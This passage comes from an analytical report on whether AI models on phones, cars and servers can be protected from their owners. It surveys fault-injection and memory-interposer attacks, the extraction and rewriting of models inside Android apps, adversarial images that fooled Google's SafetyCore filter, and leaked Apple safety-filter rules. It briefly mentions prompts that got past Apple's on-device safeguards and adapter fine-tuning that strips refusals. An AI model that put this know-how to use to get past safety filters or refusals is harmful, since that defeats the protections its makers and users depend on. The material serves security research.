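Almost every lock described so far depends on a chip working as intended, and the designs that run a whole model in protected hardware aren't meant to stop attackers who tamper with the chip. Researchers have since used tampering to get past the protection on a recent phone processor, Tesla's driving computer and the servers that cloud companies sell as confidential. Where they reported the cost of their equipment, it was under $1,000.

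### Faults in a phone's first code

Fault injection means disturbing a chip's voltage or electromagnetic environment so that the chip skips or corrupts an instruction. If that instruction is part of a security check, the chip may continue as if the check had succeeded. This can work even if the software has no bugs.

Ledger's *Is Your Smartphone’s Hardware Safe?* (2025) reports such an attack on MediaTek's Dimensity 7300, a processor in many Android phones. Ledger's security team, the Donjon, opened a phone, took out the main board and aimed electromagnetic pulses at the processor while it ran its boot ROM. The team started in February 2025 and was running its own code by early May. The boot ROM runs at the processor's highest privilege level, above Android and both of TrustZone's worlds, so the attack gave the team full control of the phone. Nobody can patch the boot ROM in phones already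 sold. Ledger sells devices for storing cryptocurrency keys, so it has an interest in showing that phones are less secure, but MediaTek's published reply doesn't dispute the result.

Only 0.1 to 1 percent of the attempts worked. That sounds like a good defence, but a failed attempt costs the attacker nothing except a restart, and the team could try about once a second. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attacker makes r attempts a second, the average wait in seconds is

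1 / (p · r)

and the chance of success within t seconds is

1 − (1 − p)ʳᵗ

If an attacker makes one attempt per second and each has a 0.1 percent chance of success, the attack takes 1,000 seconds on average, or about 17 minutes, and has a 97 percent chance of succeeding within an hour. At a 1 percent chance per attempt, the average falls to 100 seconds. For the attack to take a year on average at the same pace, the chance per attempt would have to be about 1 in 32 million.

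Ledger did not test its attack on a locked model. But someone with this much control could probably start an altered secure operating system on a phone that uses a design like TZ-LLM, and use it to decrypt and save the model's weights. The chip could prevent that by tying the decryption key to the exact software it started, provided the attacker couldn't also fake the chip's measurement of that software. The attack leaves the boot ROM unchanged, so an owner would probably have to repeat it after every restart to keep running an altered model, but it would only need to work once to copy the weights.

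### Flaws in the software around the secure world

In March 2026 Ledger disclosed a separate flaw in MediaTek phones that requires no pulses. The team connected a switched-off CMF Phone 1 to a laptop by USB and broke its basic protections within 45 seconds. It also recovered the PIN and decrypted the phone's storage (Mitchell, 2026, *Critical MediaTek flaw lets attackers steal phone crypto*).

The mistake was in the preloader, the program that the boot ROM starts, so MediaTek could fix it. Beebom reports that the company issued patches on January 5, 2026, for chips in phones from budget models to flagships. The Block's *Ledger researchers expose Android flaw enabling wallet seed theft in seconds* reports that Ledger's technology chief urged all users to update. But an owner who wants to access a model would not install the patch.

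CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-20435* (2026), an entry from Croatia's national computer emergency team, rates the flaw's severity at only 4.6 out of 10. The scoring formula gives lower scores to attacks that require physical access. This makes sense for ranking dangers to the public, but the flaws most useful to an owner can then look minor on a list of things to fix.

Programs that run inside TrustZone have had flaws as well. In 2016 the security researcher Gal Beniamini used two such flaws to extract the key that ties Android's storage encryption to the chip from Qualcomm's secure world. Both flaws had already been patched, but he pointed out that an attacker holding the phone could reinstall older software and exploit them. A version counter blocks the older software only if the maker raises the counter when it patches a flaw.

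### Tesla's driving computer

The attack on Tesla's Autopilot computer comes closest to a real test of a locked AI model, because Tesla designed the computer's protections partly to keep the model from competitors, and the attackers had physical access to the device. Three doctoral students at TU Berlin presented the attack, on the HW3 version of the computer, in December 2023. They had bought a circuit board from a local scrap dealer, according to The Berliner's *Berlin students hack Tesla’s autopilot mode*, and their tools cost about 600 euros, according to Hackread's *Researchers Crack Tesla Autopilot with 'Elon Mode,' Access Critical Data*.

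Keysight (2024), a company that tests hardware security, explains that a security processor on Tesla's chip controls secure boot and verifies the signatures of all later software. Students briefly disturbed that processor's supply voltage and got the computer to run software that Tesla hadn't signed. The abstract of their talk, published by the hacker association CCC, says they could then extract arbitrary code, user data, and the unique key that identifies the computer to Tesla's servers. They also recovered a deleted video with location data.

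*Glitching AP4*, by Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, describes nearly the same attack on the newer HW4, where they found no new defences against it. They made 60,083 attempts on one chip, and 292 succeeded, about 1 in 206. At 33 attempts a second, a success took about six seconds on average.

Tesla's HW4 computer protects its weights more thoroughly than any of the phone prototypes do. Tesla sends the encrypted weights with a key that it has encrypted for that one computer. The decrypted weights never leave the accelerator's secure memory. But a small safety processor on the chip handles the key first, and it keeps the decrypted key in its own working memory. Kühnapfel and colleagues list this key among the things an attacker can extract.

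The researchers name the weights as the main Tesla intellectual property at risk, but they don't show any decrypted weights. The chip's root key seems to be safe, because software can have the encryption circuits use it but can't read it. The researchers recommend handling other keys the same way, which suggests that Tesla could have protected the weights' key better without new technology.

### Tapping a server's memory

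Intel and AMD sell server processors that encrypt the memory of a protected program or virtual machine, so that even the company running the server can't read it. In 2025, researchers published three attacks on this memory. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. The attackers also controlled the server's operating system, as an owner would.

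All three exploit a shortcut in the encryption. As *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains, identical data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value as long as the key stays the same. An observer can't decrypt that value but can recognise it the next time it appears. If a program reads only a few possible values, the observer can compile a dictionary of their encrypted forms and work out which value the program used.

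Researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue used this method in WireTap, which extracted an attestation key from Intel's SGX. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the interposer can be built from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed the second attack, Battering RAM, which actively redirects memory addresses to get at protected data on both Intel's and AMD's servers. According to KU Leuven, the device cost under 50 euros. Both companies had changed their software in response to the same team's earlier attack, BadRAM, but Battering RAM gets around those changes.

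The WireTap team then extended its method to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, report that hobbyists could carry out the DDR5 attack for under $1,000 with tweezers, simple soldering irons and outdated measuring equipment. Earlier work had estimated that such a set-up would cost around $170,000. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, writes that the attack takes three minutes.

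Stealing an attestation key can do more damage than reading one machine's memory. The WireTap researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that a stolen key lets an attacker pose as genuine SGX hardware while running the code without protection. Chuang and colleagues took a key from an Intel server whose status was fully up to date, then used it to sign reports for unprotected software. They also passed Nvidia's attestation for protected graphics processors by presenting a report from a different computer. One of the programs they ran unprotected this way was an interface to a language model.

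A model maker that sends its decryption key only to approved hardware would also send it to an impostor using a stolen attestation key. Revoking the attestation key afterwards wouldn't get the weights back.

### Successors in 2026

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) stops the processor's writes from reaching memory, so the processor later reads old data instead of new. The encryption doesn't reveal this, because old data still decrypts correctly. The parts for one interposer cost $159, and unlike the one in TEE.fail, it works at the memory's full speed. On Intel's TDX, which protects whole virtual machines, the researchers switched another virtual machine into debug mode and copied its memory. They also gave their own machine the recorded identity of a trusted one, and it passed attestation.

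Intel offers a stronger mode that would block the first of these results but not the second. The effect on AMD's chips is more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

Some of the year's attacks required no access to the hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes a flaw that let a server's operator read protected memory and forge attestation reports, with a reported success rate of 100 percent. AMD issued firmware updates. In September, XCA's *Mior* (2026) presented another software-only attack on the same protection, which again tampers with how the processor routes its memory traffic. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) goes further and uses software alone to extract the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan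 processors. Software attacks are easier to fix than a tapped memory bus, although no update can change a root secret fixed in the chip at the factory. They are also much easier to share.

The table compares the attacks that require the device itself.

| Target | Equipment | Access | Result | Can a patch fix it? | Vendor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MediaTek Dimensity 7300 boot ROM (2025) | Openly published tools; cost not reported | Opened phone, main board removed | Full control of the phone | No | Out of scope for a consumer chip |
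| MediaTek preloader (2026) | Laptop and USB cable | Phone switched off | PIN and decrypted storage | Yes | Issued a patch |
| Tesla Autopilot HW3 (2023) | About €600 | Circuit board outside the car | Code, user data and a unique key | Doubtful, since the flaw is in how the chip starts | No new defence in HW4 |
| WireTap on Intel SGX (2025) | Under $1,000 | Server's memory slot | Attestation key | No | Out of scope |
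| Battering RAM on Intel and AMD servers (2025) | Under €50 | Server's memory slot | Access to protected memory | No, though a stronger mode on newer Intel chips helps | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail on Intel and AMD servers (2025) | Under $1,000 | Server's memory slot | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from an AMD virtual machine | No | Out of scope |
| DDRop on Intel and AMD servers (2026) | $159 in parts | Server's memory slot, briefly | Forged attestation on Intel; smaller effect on AMD | No simple patch | Outside the threat model |

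### What carries over to phones

Ledger attacked phones, so its results apply to them directly. The Tesla result applies most directly to cars, robots and other machines with a dedicated AI computer. It is also relevant to phones, since their secure boot relies on the same kind of check at start-up, but the six-second average on Tesla's chip doesn't predict how long an attack on another chip would take.

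The server attacks are the least applicable to phones. De Meulemeester and colleagues say that owners of everyday phones and laptops needn't worry about DDRop. Servers have removable memory modules, so an attacker can plug an interposer into the slot. Phone makers solder the memory down, often directly on top of the processor, and nobody has shown that the cheap server interposers can be adapted to that. But if someone tapped a phone's memory, a model running in TrustZone would be less protected than one on a server, because TrustZone on its own doesn't encrypt the secure world's memory. The attacker could read the weights directly, without needing a dictionary.

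Phones with Arm's new architecture may encrypt that memory, and the server attacks don't suggest that an attacker could then read the weights. Intel's encryption works on 16-byte blocks. At 2 bits per weight, one block holds 64 weights and can take 2¹²⁸ values, far too many for a dictionary. The keys are the more likely target, because a program that signs something may look up the same few values again and again. An attacker could therefore get even well-encrypted weights by stealing the key that unlocks the file or proves the phone's identity.

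### Why vendors exclude physical attacks

A vendor's threat model defines which attackers a product should withstand. MediaTek told Ledger that electromagnetic attacks are outside its threat model for the Dimensity 7300, because the chip is for consumer products and "not for applications such as finance". MediaTek recommended that makers of products with higher security requirements, such as cryptocurrency wallets, build in suitable countermeasures.

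Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by citing a 2021 document in which it had said that this memory encryption gives limited protection against someone with physical access. Intel (2025) said in October that TEE.fail didn't change its position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation, for the same reason.

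These exclusions are easier to defend than they sound. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers used encryption that changed with every write, and *TEE Anchor* notes that it resisted this class of attack. But the older design supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory, according to Chuang and colleagues, and Intel wanted up to a terabyte for servers. Intel gave up the stronger protection to get there and has since discontinued the consumer version, partly because of its performance. (Apple's phone model, at about 750 megabytes, would not have fitted into the older design in one piece.)

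Cloud companies also physically secure their data centres, so the vendors could reasonably expect them to keep strangers away from the memory slots. Some customers now want proof of this, and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes tying attestation to a physically secured data centre. This helps against a stranger with a forged attestation report, but not when a model maker's customers are supposed to take the device home.

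A vendor that excludes physical attacks from its security promises may decline to fix the flaw after one succeeds, and a model maker would have little ground to complain.

### Defences that raise the cost

Chip designers can make fault injection much slower by running each security check twice, so that an attacker has to disturb both runs. If the two faults are independent, which they may not be, the chance of success per attempt falls from p to p². The average wait would rise from six seconds to about 21 minutes on Tesla's HW4, and to somewhere between three hours and 12 days on the MediaTek chip. An owner with unlimited time can still leave the equipment running, so designers would need to combine several such measures.

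A chip could also count disturbances and disable itself after too many. If it allowed 100 attempts and each had a 0.1 percent chance of success, the attacker would succeed on about one phone in ten. This would protect the owner of a stolen phone quite well, but an attacker who wants the weights could move on to another phone. False alarms would also ruin honest customers' phones.

Ledger recommends a secure element, a separate chip that specialists test against physical attacks to the standard used for credit cards. Some caution is warranted, because researchers have repeatedly broken simpler security chips. *Triple Exploit Chain with Laser Fault Injection on a Secure Element* (Hériveaux, 2022) recounts how Ledger's team broke one of Microchip's security chips with a laser in 2020 and a successor in 2021, the second time with two laser pulses. Microchip released a revised version, and Hériveaux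 found three more vulnerabilities. The revisions had changed the chip's fixed software but not the silicon that made it vulnerable. In *DeepCover DS28C36*, Abdellatif and Hériveaux also used a double laser attack to defeat an Analog Devices chip that one hardware wallet relied on. Aiming a laser at the right spot inside a chip takes more skill and better equipment than holding a coil over it, so these chips did make attacks harder, even though they failed.

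Some designs have resisted attack better. Ledger mentions that newer processors fixed the boot ROM flaws that had opened older iPhones and some MediaTek phones, and that nobody had published equivalent flaws since. Google's recent Pixel phones and Apple's iPhones keep important secrets in separate security processors, which Beebom considers better protection against physical attacks than a TEE that shares the main processor. But a lack of published attacks is weak evidence of security, because someone who finds a flaw may keep it secret or sell it. The separate security processors can also guard only the key, because the decrypted weights are too large for them.

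### Who could repeat this

None of these experiments shows that an ordinary owner could do the same. Ledger's specialists worked for about three months before they could carry out their attack in minutes, and the Tesla team measured its success rate on a single chip. The equipment can be cheap, but most of the difficulty is in knowing where and when to aim it. An owner would also have to take apart a working phone or car computer and risk destroying it. These obstacles protect the integrity of the model on most people's phones much better than they protect the secrecy of the weights, since a single specialist could expose them.

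Repeating an attack may also take less skill than the first success. Ledger used fault-injection tools that it had already published, and *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the DDRop team has released its circuit board designs, firmware and attack code. To exploit a flaw like the one in MediaTek's preloader, an owner needs only somebody else's program, a laptop, a cable and an unpatched phone.

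## What has been found on phones in use

To read a model's weights on phones in use, researchers have rarely needed to open the device or find a flaw in its protected hardware, as they did in the laboratory. App makers often leave the weights where ordinary software can read them, and several surveys of Android apps have measured how often. Most of the models surveyed are small and do jobs such as recognising a face or reading a bank card, and none of the surveys reports taking a model out of a TEE. The results are therefore good evidence of app makers' habits, but they tell us little about how well protected hardware would work if app makers used it.

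### Models stored in readable form

An Android app reaches the phone as a package that anyone can download and unpack. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, collected 46,753 apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores, and wrote a program to search the packages for machine learning software and model files. It found 1,468 apps with both. To judge whether a model was encrypted, the program calculated the file's entropy, which measures how evenly it uses the 256 possible values of a byte:

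H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of bytes that have the value i. A file that repeats a single value scores 0, and one that uses all 256 equally often scores 8. Encryption makes a file look random, so encrypted models score very close to 8. Unencrypted models typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5. The researchers set the threshold for encryption at 7.99 and excluded compressed files, which can also score high.

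By this test, 602 of the 1,468 apps (41 percent) did not protect their models at all. The share was much higher on Google Play, where only 47 of 178 apps used encryption. The program's flags were nearly always correct, but it missed 30 of 219 apps known to use machine learning and can't inspect models that apps download after installation, so the totals are somewhat too low.

*SoK* describes a larger search with the same program, covering about 210,000 Android apps from 2020 onwards. It found about 16,500 models, about 3,000 of them distinct. The researchers could read 48.81 percent of all the models directly from the app packages, or 33.83 percent counting each model once. The success rate rose over the period, even though more defences had become available. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, a review of attacks and defences by Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), describes all 16,500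 models as extracted, but that is the number found, and the 48.81 percent rate implies that about 8,000 were extracted.

Decrypting a one-megabyte model took 0.02 seconds in a test on a Pixel 6 phone, so speed doesn't explain why so many apps leave their models unencrypted. Sun and colleagues contacted 12 major vendors whose models had leaked, and five replied. One had not known that its models could leak, and another had not realised what a leak could lead to. Two said they had no practical way to protect their models, and one of those was waiting for hardware that could do it.

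### Models that apps encrypt

Encryption protects a model from someone who has only the app package, but a phone's owner can look for the decrypted model in memory while the app runs. Sun and colleagues tested 82 apps with off-the-shelf tools that inspect a running app's memory. They got the model running in only 29, partly because many of the others required a local bank account or phone number. They copied the decrypted model from 18 of the 29. They report this as 66 percent, but 18 out of 29 is 62 percent.

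App makers often license the same model from the same supplier, so these 18 successes exposed models used in 347 apps. Including the 602 apps that had no protection, a moderately skilled person could have taken the models from 949 of the 1,468 apps, or about 65 percent.

A second layer of encryption did not protect the models in one loan app. The app encrypted each model and then the bundle containing them, but the researchers still found the models fully decrypted in memory.

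Later attempts with the same method were less successful. *SoK* reports trying it on ten randomly chosen encrypted models without getting a complete, usable copy of any of them. *THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports trying it on several apps and failing with nearly half of the encrypted models. Some copies lacked the description of inputs and outputs needed to use the model. In other cases, the app used an unfamiliar decryption routine, and the memory the tool searched was empty.

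More advanced attacks also worked poorly outside the laboratory. One works out a model's structure from the phone's memory traffic. The *SoK* team reproduced its published results, but the attack failed on models from real apps. A second attack tries to recover the weights by disturbing memory, but its software supported only four outdated architectures. A third trains a copy on the model's outputs. The team had found eight models in the format this attack required, but none would load.

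These failures are weak evidence that the models were safe. Most happened because a research tool didn't fit the app or the researchers couldn't create an account, rather than because a defence stopped them. Someone who wants to get at the model on their own phone probably already has an account, and can spend months adapting a tool to that one app.

### Using a model without copying it

*DeMistify* (Ren, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) reports the highest success rate, without trying to read the weights. It describes a tool that finds the part of an app that runs the model, then writes a script that makes the app run the model on any input the researcher chooses. This worked in 1,250 of 1,511 top apps from Google Play, or 83 percent. The tool got past licence checks, and it also worked with most of the 821 apps that stored their models in custom formats, because each app's own software could read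 them.

The surveys' results look contradictory mainly because they count different things.

| Study | What the researchers tested | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, packages | 1,468 apps with models | The model is readable in the package | 41% |
| Sun and colleagues, memory | 29 apps whose models they could run | They copied the decrypted model | 62%, or 22% of all 82 apps they tried |
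| *SoK*, packages | About 16,500 models | The model is readable in the package | 49%, or 34% of different models |
| *SoK*, memory | 10 encrypted models | They copied a complete, usable model | 0% |
| Huang and colleagues, memory | Encrypted models in several apps | They copied a complete, usable model | Slightly over half |
| Ren and colleagues | 1,511 top apps | The model answers inputs of their choice | 83% |

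If each of the ten models in *SoK* had a 62 percent chance of leaking, the chance that none would leak is less than 1 in 10,000. But the 62 percent rate excludes apps that the researchers couldn't get running, which *SoK* counts as failures. The 22 percent rate includes them, and at that rate the chance of ten failures in a row is about 8 percent, which is low but could easily happen.

Ren and colleagues' result matters least for removing refusals, because running a model freely doesn't let anyone fine-tune it. Someone who can run the model freely can still prompt it without limit or train a copy on its answers, and a trusted execution environment (TEE) would not necessarily prevent either.

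These figures don't measure how likely a phone's built-in assistant is to leak. The largest model Sun and colleagues list is 20 megabytes, compared with about 750 for Apple's phone model in 2025. A company that has spent heavily on a language model would presumably protect it more carefully than the maker of a photo app would protect its model. Still, some of the leaked models were valuable. Half of those Sun and colleagues extracted came from commercial suppliers, one of which, Face++, charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence to use its software offline.

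### Rewriting models inside real apps

To run an altered model on the phone, an owner needs to read the model's weights and get the phone to accept the changed version. Ordinary apps do little to prevent either step.

Huang and colleagues designed THEMIS to help app stores detect stolen models. It adds a watermark to a model already inside a finished app, which requires changing the model's weights. Most of the models they tested were in TensorFlow Lite, a format that Google intended for running models, not for editing or training them. They used the format's published specification to build an editable copy of each model, changed some of its weights and put it back in the app. This worked in 327 of 403 apps from Google Play (81 percent), including apps for recognising skin cancer and banknotes. They didn't need the original training data, because THEMIS calculates the new weights without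 retraining the model.

Android checks an app's signature before installing it, but this is only a modest obstacle to an owner, who can generally sign an altered app with a new key and install it as a separate app. A server that the app relies on could still reject the altered version, but not if the app works offline.

Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe two earlier attacks on the integrity of models in apps. In 2021, researchers using a method called DeepPayload added hidden behaviour to the models in 54 of 116 apps, without retraining them. In 2023, another team altered the software that prepares images for the models, but not the models themselves, and compromised 81.56 percent of 320 apps. A check like AttestLLM's, which examines only the weights, would not detect the second attack, so an integrity check also has to cover the software around the model.

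These experiments all used models that sort images or do similar tasks, and none of the models had refusals to remove. But they show that a file format without an editing function does not stop people from altering the model.

### SafetyCore, a filter that everyone could read

The best-documented case of a safety model on ordinary phones is SafetyCore, a system service that Google introduced on Android in November 2024. It checks images for sensitive content such as nudity. In 2025, only Google Messages used it, blurring flagged images and showing a warning. The model runs on the phone so that users don't have to send private pictures to a server.

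In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) examined the service on a Pixel 6. All three work for Skyld AI, a French company that protects AI models, so they have a commercial interest in showing that unprotected models are dangerous. However, they describe their methods in enough detail for others to check.

SafetyCore had downloaded the model as an unencrypted file in ordinary TensorFlow Lite format. The researchers recovered all of it, including the structure and the weights. The model takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and gives four scores, at least one of which exceeds 0.5 when the image is explicit.

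Google had compressed the weights to 8-bit whole numbers, which makes them harder to use for calculating an attack. But the file also contains the two numbers needed to approximately reverse the compression, a scale s and a zero point z. A stored value q stands for the weight

w ≈ s · (q − z)

If s is 0.02 and z is 10, a stored value of 60 stands for a weight of about 1. The researchers converted the whole model this way and noticed no significant difference between the rebuilt version and the original.

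They used the weights to calculate tiny changes to an image that would have the greatest effect on the model's scores, without altering the model on the phone. Google Messages blurred three harmless pictures and warned of explicit content after changes that a person would hardly notice. The researchers say the same method can also get an explicit picture past the filter, but for ethical reasons they chose not to illustrate this. The program that calculates the changes is less than 30 lines long.

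The attacker here is the sender, not the owner of the phone where the filter fails. Google gave every phone the same model, so the sender can study it on one phone and use the result against someone else's. An integrity check on the recipient's phone would not help, because the filter there is still the one Google approved. Keeping the weights secret would help to some extent. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report a test on real phone models in which attacks that used the weights succeeded 89.03 percent of the time, compared with 10.23 percent for attacks that didn't.

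Guyomard and colleagues also tried to reconstruct typical training images from the model, but failed. Success would have meant a serious privacy problem. They report no response from Google. A new version of the model might recognise the altered images, but if Google stored it the same way, an attacker could repeat the calculation. Training the model on altered images would make it more robust, but usually less accurate.

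### Apple's filters and adapters

The surveys cover only Android. Apple protects its built-in language model mostly through the operating system. Apps send requests to the model through Apple's software and never receive the model file. An iPhone's owner can get administrator access only by jailbreaking the phone, which means breaking its restrictions. A Mac's owner already has administrator access and can also turn off the system protection that was on when Simon traced the model's activity. If a Mac and an iPhone share a model, an owner who wants the weights therefore has little reason to attack the iPhone.

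In 2025, a developer published decrypted copies of Apple's safety-filter files on the code-sharing site GitHub. The files list words and patterns that Apple's software rejects or replaces. Apple had encrypted them, but the software that applies the rules has to decrypt them first, as with the models in encrypted apps. Knowing some of the filter's rules makes it easier to write text that avoids them. The publication did not expose the model's weights, and it isn't evidence that anyone had switched the filter off.

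Apple allows one kind of change to the model: developers can train adapters that teach it a new skill, and use them in their apps. They have to retrain an adapter whenever Apple releases a new version of the model. They also need Apple's permission before an app with an adapter can go on sale.

An adapter can change the model's answers while leaving Apple's own files unchanged, which makes it harder to say what counts as an unaltered model. Fine-tuning with adapters is a common way to remove refusals from open models. The separate filters would still screen the request and the answer, but a maker that wants its model to keep refusing has to check the adapters too, or rely on filters that the adapters can't affect.

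Researchers at RSAC, which runs a large annual security conference, bypassed the safeguards on Apple's on-device model with specially constructed prompts, without modifying the model or its filters.

### AISeal, a vault for the owner's data

Google is now bringing the kind of hardware isolation that the TEE prototypes used to AI on Android phones. *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, October 7, 2026) announced AISeal, a single protected virtual machine that several AI services share. AISeal uses protected KVM, the hypervisor that Moon and colleagues extended for ASGARD.

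The vault is intended to hold a database of personal information from sources such as emails, messages and calendars, which AISeal keeps in encrypted storage. It is also intended to run language models, and assistants that use both the models and the database. For example, an assistant could look up the owner's appointments, have a model summarise them, and send only the summary back to Android, while the raw data stays in the vault.

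Google says the design is meant to protect this personal data even if an attacker takes over the whole operating system. The attacker is assumed to be someone other than the owner, such as the author of a malicious app. Ang and Jiang do not present AISeal as a way to hide a model from the phone's owner or to stop the owner from changing it.

Language models don't run in the vault yet. Google has designed AISeal to run them through "future integrations with AICore", the Android service that manages Google's built-in models. Ang and Jiang don't say when this would happen, how much memory the vault would need, or how much it would slow a model down.

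If the models do move into the vault, the same barrier could keep their weights from an owner who has taken control of Android. For this to work, Google would also have to encrypt the model file in storage and release the key only to the vault, much as ASGARD does. Google could put the safety filters in the vault as well.

Even then, the vault would depend on the hypervisor and on everything that starts before it. Ledger's attack on the MediaTek chip took control in the boot ROM, before any hypervisor had loaded. That attack requires opening the phone and aiming electromagnetic pulses at its processor, which an owner can do but a malicious app can't. AISeal could therefore serve its stated purpose well and still fail to keep a model from the phone's owner.

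## Copy protection for films, music and games

Since the 1990s, film studios, record companies and game publishers have tried to keep files from the owners of the devices that hold them, which Google didn't design AISeal to do. Millions of customers have had this copy protection at home, and some badly wanted to break it. Most new designs were a response to the failure of an earlier one.

### DVDs and music CDs

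The DVD industry introduced the Content Scramble System (CSS) around 1996. Each licensed manufacturer of players received secret keys, and each disc carried its own key in a form that any licensed player could unlock. In October 1999, three programmers released DeCSS, which decrypted the discs without a licence. It used a key that had not been properly hidden in a software player.

The encryption was also weak. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a home computer testing a million a second would try them all in 13 days. The industry couldn't simply switch to a stronger system, because players already sold would not have played the new discs. Instead, it sued people who distributed DeCSS, and it designed stronger copy protection for the next generation of discs.

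Record companies had a harder problem because CDs were unencrypted and no CD player could play encrypted audio, so copy protection could work only on computers. In 2005, Sony BMG sold millions of CDs that installed software when a customer put one into a Windows PC. The software interfered with copying and hid itself from the computer's owner. It had no effect on people who stopped Windows from starting a disc's software automatically.

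In October 2005, the security researcher Mark Russinovich reported finding copy-protection software from a Sony BMG music disc on his computer. The software hid any file whose name began with certain characters, so malware writers could hide their own files by naming them the same way. Sony BMG recalled the discs within weeks, but its first removal tool opened another security hole. In 2009, Apple's iTunes store began selling music from all the major record companies without copy protection.

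### A lock designed for repair

The film industry replaced CSS with the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), which reached shops with the first HD DVDs in April 2006 and also protects Blu-ray discs. Its 128-bit keys have too many possible values for an attacker to try them all. Its designers expected that someone would eventually extract keys from a player, so they included a way to recover. Schneier on Security's *More AACS Cracking* (2007) said the interesting thing to watch would be how well the recovery worked. AACS is the best test of whether a maker can restore copy protection after someone breaks it.

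CITP, Princeton University's technology policy centre, explains that AACS has three layers of keys. Each player holds secret device keys, from which it can calculate a much larger set of processing keys. Each film has a title key, and the disc carries several copies of it, encrypted with different processing keys. The player finds a copy it can open, calculates the processing key for that copy, recovers the title key and uses it to decrypt the film.

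To revoke a player, the authority that runs AACS omits from new discs every encrypted copy of the title key that the player could open. It keeps the number of copies small by arranging all players in a tree. One processing key can let every player on a branch open the same copy, except those on a smaller branch within it. Revoking r players takes at most 2r − 1 encrypted copies, so revoking 1,000 players takes at most 1,999, or about 32 kilobytes at 16 bytes each.

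Attackers began with the least useful keys, title keys, which each unlock a single film. In December 2006, a free program appeared that could decrypt a film if the user supplied its title key. People extracted these keys from software players and shared them online. In February 2007, a Doom9 forum member known as Arnezami extracted a processing key. Because of a quirk in how the industry had chosen keys for the first discs, this one key opened every HD DVD and Blu-ray disc then on sale. The authority tried to suppress the key with legal notices, and people responded by republishing it more than a million times, according to Boing Boing (2007).

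Revoking the affected software players at once would have stopped honest customers from playing new discs, so the authority first had the makers issue free updates with new keys. Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007) explains that the makers also had to restructure their programs, because otherwise attackers could have found the new keys by repeating the same steps. The licence also entitled player makers to 90 days' notice, according to Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again*.

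The first discs with the revocation went on sale on May 22, 2007. Customers who got them early confirmed that the leaked keys no longer worked. But SlySoft, a company in Antigua that sold copying software, had already updated its program to copy the new discs. It had apparently extracted a key from another player and kept it secret until the authority had revoked all the others. Someone also published a new processing key the day after the release.

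### How long each repair lasted

The authority kept issuing new versions of the key data on its discs. The table shows the versions for which both dates are known, at least approximately.

| Version | First discs | Broken | Time it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 18, 2006 | February 13, 2007 | 10 months |
| 3 | May 22, 2007 | May 17, 2007 | None |
| 7 | April 6, 2008 | April 11, 2008 | 5 days |
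| 8 | August 26, 2008 | August 26, 2008 | None |
| 9 | About September 3, 2008 | March 20, 2009 | About 6½ months |
| 12 | October 9, 2008 | April 6, 2009 | About 6 months |

The last two versions look much stronger, but those dates are when hobbyists reported success. A commercial program may have copied the discs earlier.

How well revocation works depends on how quickly each side reacts. If attackers need *a* days to break each new version and the authority needs *b* days to replace it, new discs are safe *a* / (*a* + *b*) of the time. Princeton CITP guessed in April 2007 that attackers would need about three weeks. If each replacement requires 90 days' notice, new discs are safe 21 / 111, or 19 percent, of the time. An attacker who keeps spare keys, as SlySoft apparently did, reduces this to zero.

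The maker of an AI model could react faster, because it doesn't have to press discs and ship them to shops. It could send phones a new model with a new key within days of closing a security hole. But if the hole is in the boot ROM, the owner can extract the new key the same way.

The authority also had to work out which player to revoke. It could do this fairly easily when attackers distributed a program, since it could make test discs that only some players' keys would open. A reader of Princeton CITP's blog pointed out that each disc could halve the list of suspects. Even with two billion possible sets of player keys, 31 discs would be enough. But *AACS and Processing Key* (Metzger, 2007) quotes the cryptographer Hal Finney, who noted that publishing only a processing key reveals little about which device it came from. In this case, the attackers had made little effort to hide their source.

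Sometimes the authority had a reason not to revoke a key it knew was compromised. Princeton CITP's *AACS* (2007) describes an attacker who secretly holds a player's device keys and publishes title keys for a few films each week. If the authority revokes the device keys, the attacker has no reason to keep them secret and can publish them, which exposes every disc released so far. If it does nothing, most of the old films stay protected, but the attacker can decrypt new ones too. The authority should revoke only if protecting new films is worth more than protecting old ones. An attacker who understands this can publish just slowly enough to avoid revocation.

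An AI company concerned only with profit would usually choose revocation, because a new model is worth more than an old one. But if the old model could help someone do serious harm, revocation might provoke the leak the company most wanted to prevent.

Revocation restored protection for new discs, at least briefly. It couldn't protect discs people already owned, because nobody could change the encryption on them, and it couldn't recall films that people had already copied. It wouldn't be able to recall leaked model weights either.

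### The key that made all the other keys

Revocation is useless if attackers can make new keys as fast as the authority revokes them. This happened to High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), which Intel introduced in 2000 to encrypt video on the cable between a player and a screen.

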